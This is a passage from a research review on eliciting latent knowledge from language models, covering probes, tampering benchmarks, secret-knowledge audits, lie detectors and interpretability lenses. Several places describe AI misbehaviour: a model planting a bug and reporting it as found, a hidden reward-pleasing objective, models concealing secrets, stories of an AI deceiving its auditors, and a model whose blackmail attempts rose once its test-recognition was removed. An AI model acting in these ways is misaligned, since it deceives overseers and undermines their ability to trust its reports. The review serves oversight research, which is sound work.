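In Alice's contexts the correct answer is also the model's output, so a probe trained on her labels could learn to read either one, much as ARC's reporter could become a direct translator or a human simulator. In Bob's contexts, probes on the middle layers mostly still read the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes read Bob's answer. Training therefore favoured probes that read the correct answer in this case, a possibility that the 2026 impossibility theorem leaves open, but this depended on choosing the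 right layer.

The researchers also tried probes that need almost no labels. One uses a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to about one, which resembles ARC's idea of checking a reporter for consistency. These probes rarely picked up Bob's answers, but they recovered only 54% of the gap. Needing so few labels was supposed to be an advantage because the probe could be trained on every question instead of only Alice's easy ones, but when the researchers trained it that way, it recovered 15%.

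The questions were clear, and both the name and the difficulty changed between training and test. But the hard questions were hard only for the models. The researchers knew all the answers, and they point out that they couldn't have measured progress otherwise. The models had also presumably learned much of the arithmetic before being trained to make mistakes, so the truth may have been unusually easy to find. The main experiments changed only a small part of each model. When the researchers retrained whole models, the share of the gap that the best probe recovered fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

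### A vault written in code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest laboratory version of the SmartVault. The vault is a list in a short Python program, and it initially contains a Diamond object. A protector and a robber each take several actions, and the program then prints three measurements: the shine of the shiniest item, the hardness of the hardest item, and a description of the contents.

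In one program, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond in the vault and rewrites the vault to always report a diamond's shine and description. All three measurements still look right after the robber takes the diamond.

A small language model, the predictor, learned to predict the measurements from the code. It trained on 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. The trusted programs came from 29 easy templates, and the untrusted ones came from these and 76 hard templates. In 10% of the untrusted programs, every measurement indicated that the diamond was there although it was gone. The task was to turn the predictor into a diamond detector without any true labels for the untrusted programs. The score was the probability that the detector would rank a program in which the diamond was there above one in which the measurements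 falsely indicated that it was.

One method trains a probe to recognise programs whose measurements disagree, for example because the hardness looks right and the shine doesn't. These programs usually involve something like failed tampering, and the hope is that the probe will also detect tampering that succeeds. Like ARC's argument about the torn screen, this method relies on failed attempts. Another method removes from the activations the direction that encodes whether the measurements all look right, and then trains a probe on the trusted programs, so the probe has to use other information, ideally whether the diamond is there.

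Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. It's unclear whether any came close to a probe trained on the true labels, because Roger and colleagues write in one place that none did and in another that four did.

The other three datasets were harder. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to meet a profit target and sometimes deceives its auditors instead. A probe trained on the trusted stories tended to rank the deceptions above the real successes. In another, a model had to tell correct functions from incorrect ones that still passed their tests, and no method closed much of the gap.

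The researchers defined the diamond as safe if the list contains a Diamond object at the end, even if a thief took the original and left another real one. This made the question unambiguous, and they knew the answer for every program. For the stories, though, they treated as correct GPT-4's opinion about whether the money would really be in the account, so the experiment measured agreement with another model.

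Roger and colleagues left out of the diamond test any program in which the diamond is still there but at least one measurement would have looked right without it. A diamond detector should answer "yes" to such a program, while a tampering detector should raise an alarm. Their reason was that either kind of detector could remove the incentive to tamper. That's reasonable for their purpose, but it means the test can't show whether a method learned to detect the diamond or only to detect that something was odd.

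### Secrets that researchers put there

Later experiments gave models something to hide. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it.
- One follows an instruction written in a code called Base64 but never reveals what the instruction is.
- One gives advice that fits a user of a particular gender, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

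A weaker model acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret, with or without help from various techniques. In the most effective one, the researchers wrote the beginning of the audited model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This technique and a similar one succeeded more than 90% of the time when the secret was the instruction or the gender. They worked less well for the word, probably because training had strongly discouraged the model from producing it.

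Methods that read the activations also helped the auditor, but less. When a model is asked directly for its secret, it can refuse without using the secret, so its activations often don't contain it. A probe can find only what a model is representing at that moment, so to use one on the vault, the owner might have to make sure the predictor was working on a forecast that depended on the diamond.

Cywiński and colleagues also corrected an earlier draft, in which they had trained the word and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret all the time, so methods that read activations looked unrealistically effective on the word model. The same could happen in any experiment where researchers implant the knowledge they're looking for.

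These questions were clear and the researchers knew the answers. But unlike the vault's owner, the auditors knew that there was a secret and what kind it was, and for gender they had only two options.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic test in which an examiner mixes a true detail of a crime with made-up ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. The researchers show a model a question with several candidate answers and read from its activations which one it recognises as correct. The method needs no labelled truths. Recognition scores stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 whether the model was following an instruction to deceive or had learned in training to hide its abilities. When researchers had removed the knowledge from the model, scores fell to the level seen on questions it had never been able to answer.

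This helps distinguish a model that won't answer from one that can't, but somebody has to include the right answer among the candidates. People who believe in miasma would list swamps, graveyards and dirty streets as possible causes of the flu, and reading the activations would not lead them to viruses.

### Lies on instruction and lies without one

The most common recent experiments test lie detectors, which use a model's activations to predict whether its statement is a lie. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector scored 0.94 on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.98 on one with 70 billion. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive responses in the test, and 122 of the larger model's 2,928, came without an instruction to deceive.

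The researchers then scored the two groups separately:

| Model | Detector trained on | Lies without an instruction | Lies on instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | The model's own responses | 0.61 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| 8 billion parameters | A fixed dataset | 0.54 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| 70 billion parameters | The model's own responses | 0.72 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| 70 billion parameters | A fixed dataset | 0.53 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

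The detectors may have learned to recognise something about the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. They did little better than guessing on lies the model was not instructed to tell, which are the lies a user needs to detect.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related failure in probes trained only on cases where the model answers as its instructions prescribe. In the paper's setting, the truth and the prescribed answer determine each other exactly, so researchers can't tell from the training data which one the probe has learned. The probe can then fail elsewhere, even though a simple probe could still have found the truth in the activations. This is the same ambiguity between translator and simulator, in a form researchers can calculate.

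For this reason, newer studies test detectors on kinds of lies that the detectors were not trained on. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests them on models that deny knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions, and on models that claim the opposite of their established description of themselves. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on a dataset of personas that contradict the facts. The probes differ mainly in their training data, which affects how well they distinguish lying from other features that happened to accompany it in that data.

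"Did the model lie?" is also a less clear question than "Is the diamond in the vault?" An actor who says "I am the King of Denmark" isn't lying, but people could disagree about whether a model lies when it plays a character or repeats a falsehood on request. Researchers have to define which of these cases count as lies before they score a detector. They also have to know what the model believes, so *Did you lie?* (2026) evaluates detectors on purpose-built models whose beliefs have been verified.

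### Reading words the model hasn't used

A method from the AI company Anthropic doesn't start with a question at all. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. It does this by estimating how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer:

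$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts, so it reflects what the activations generally lead to, not just their effect in a single text. Multiplying the activations at any position by $J_\ell$ and comparing the result with the model's vocabulary gives a ranked list of words.

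In one test, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, inserted one and reported it as one it had found. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its approach and "fake" as it began to add the bug, before any such word appeared in its text. Another model had acquired a hidden objective in training, which was to please the biased systems that scored its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared for a comparison model without that training.

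The researchers knew the hidden objective because other researchers had put it in the model. For ordinary models they had to interpret the words, so they also tested whether the concepts behind them affected behaviour. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in Sonnet 4.5's activations during an invented scenario that gave it a chance to blackmail someone. When the researchers removed such concepts from the activations, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 in 180 runs to 13. This is good evidence that the model had recognised the test and that this affected its behaviour.

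The lens can only show concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, which are usually short words. "Prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two separate words. The lens may show "spider", "legs" and "eight" but not how they relate. Some readings make no sense to people, and the researchers don't know whether these are noise or real content they don't recognise. A concept that humans have never named could appear only as scattered words, if at all.

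### Training models to be more honest

Other researchers try to change what a model says. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports two small experiments in which the model is given a description of the evaluator during training. In the first, a Llama model was trained on slanted political articles, each labeled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased articles on new topics. A grader judged 64.8% of the results even-handed, against 49.8% after the same training without labels and 49.4% with the labels shuffled. The original model, before this training, scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop.

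The second experiment used one-digit sums. A user proposes an answer and the model has to judge it. If the user is wrong, the model earns 1 for pointing this out and $s$ for agreeing. The value of $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, and the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. The researchers then tested the model with a label of 0%, lower than any it had seen:

| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
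|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These are averages over nine runs. With correct labels, six runs worked well and three failed to overcome the original model's habit of agreeing.

The sums were clear and the researchers knew the answers, but the test label only continued a pattern. Whenever $s$ was below 1, training had already rewarded the truth more than agreement. An evaluator who can't be swayed also gives the true answer to every one-digit sum, so a model that imitates such an evaluator gives the same answers to these sums as one that reports what it knows. To distinguish the two models, the researchers would need questions that the best evaluator they could imagine would get wrong.

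The Anthropic researchers also tried a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked questions such as what the most honest thing to do would be, and trained it only on principled replies. They tested it without asking it to reflect. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had planted a software bug, and asked for a progress summary. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the ethical concepts that training had added to the activations, the score rose back to 0.22.

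This is nearly a narrow question, since the bug was either real or planted. But the evidence was in the transcript, and a careful person could have labelled every case. *Split Personality Training* (2026) is closer to ARC's design, because it trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the first leaves out. Like ARC's reporter, this persona has access to the model's internal states.

### What none of these studies tests

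None of these studies creates a real ontology mismatch. The models learned from human writing, and the researchers looked for sums, secret words, genders and diamonds, which the models probably represented in roughly human terms. The Jacobian lens showed Sonnet 4.5 recognising a protein's function from its raw sequence, which few people could do by reading it, but biologists already had a word for that function. So the experiments give some support to narrow elicitation when the model and its overseers share concepts, but they don't show what would happen if the overseers needed ARC's enormous dictionary.

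None of these experiments compares a model's answer to a borderline question with what people would conclude after thinking it over. Some of the questions do have borderline cases. One of the quirky datasets asks whether a review is positive or negative, and a reviewer might love the food but hate the service. But every review has an official label, so the experiment treats the question as clear.

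The Anthropic work comes closest to testing a value question. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two outcomes where there is no generally accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. Then they made it begin its reply with the option it had liked less. The lens showed a strong "BUT", yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. It defended the forced beginning only 3% of the time when that beginning was a factual mistake or a preference that plainly didn't suit the person described.

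This suggests that a model can have an unspoken objection on a question of value, and that it may be less likely to voice such an objection than one about a factual mistake. But the researchers could recognise the objection only because the model had already told them its preference. An ambitious reporter would have to say which outcome people would endorse on reflection, which would require knowing more than its own preference.

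These results provide very little evidence about whether narrow elicitation is easier than ambitious elicitation, because none of the studies used the same method on both kinds of question.

### An experiment that would compare them

A direct comparison would need a model with unfamiliar concepts and a world where the experimenters can look up what happened. A simulated vault made of many thousands of tiny grains would provide both. The grains would form diamonds, thieves and cameras, and the computer would record the position of every grain.

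The experimenters would train two predictors to forecast the camera footage. One would also receive a list of the objects in the vault at each moment, so it would have human concepts from the start. The other would receive only footage and actions, with no human text. The experimenters would then use the true records to check that a simple probe couldn't easily find "diamond" in the second predictor, since otherwise there would be no mismatch between its concepts and human ones to study.

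They would then train reporters on ordinary nights, using labels from people who saw only the footage, and test them on nights with unfamiliar tricks. Each method would face three kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Example | How to mark the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Is the diamond in the vault?" | Look it up in the simulation's records |
| Borderline | "It's been ground up and pressed back together. Is it still the owner's diamond?" | Ask a panel that has seen the records and discussed the case |
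| Needs a new concept | "Why will this diamond crumble next week?", when the cause is a property the labellers have never heard of | See whether people who read the explanation get better at predicting which diamonds crumble |

For both clear and borderline questions, the experimenters would need a lower and an upper reference point, as in the study of quirky models. The lower one would be a human simulator, which they could train deliberately. For clear questions, the upper one would be a probe trained on the true records, which also shows how much the predictor knows. For borderline questions, it would be how often two separate panels agree. If the panels agree on 80% of cases and the simulator matches a panel on 60%, a reporter that matches a panel on 75% has closed three quarters of the gap.

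If a method closed most of the gap on clear questions for both predictors, but little of it on unclear ones, that would support ARC's view that the narrow problem is easier. If it did well on clear questions only when the predictor had human concepts, the main obstacle would be the mismatch between the predictor's concepts and ours, and avoiding unclear questions wouldn't remove it.

The experimenters should also test whether clear answers are enough to choose a good plan. Two owners could search the same million plans in the same way. One would ask only clear questions, including whether the footage looks normal for the usual reason, and reject any suspicious plan. The other would also use the reporter's forecast of the panel's verdict. A panel with full access to the records would then judge the chosen plans.

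The experiment should include some strange plans that are good, such as one that rebuilds a cracked diamond grain by grain. The experimenters could then count how many good plans the cautious owner rejected and how many thefts each owner approved. They could also check whether the search led her to disputed outcomes more often than a random choice of plans would. If it did, even an honest narrow reporter would leave her with a problem that ARC's argument assumes she can avoid.

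The main danger is that designers would tune a reporter, perhaps unintentionally, on answers they could look up. Roger and colleagues kept true labels out of their training but used them to choose which methods to feature in the main part of their paper. To avoid this, one team could build the vault and keep its records, while another designed the reporters and handed them over before seeing any results. The second team would then be in nearly the same position as the vault's owner, except that someone could eventually tell them whether the diamond was there.
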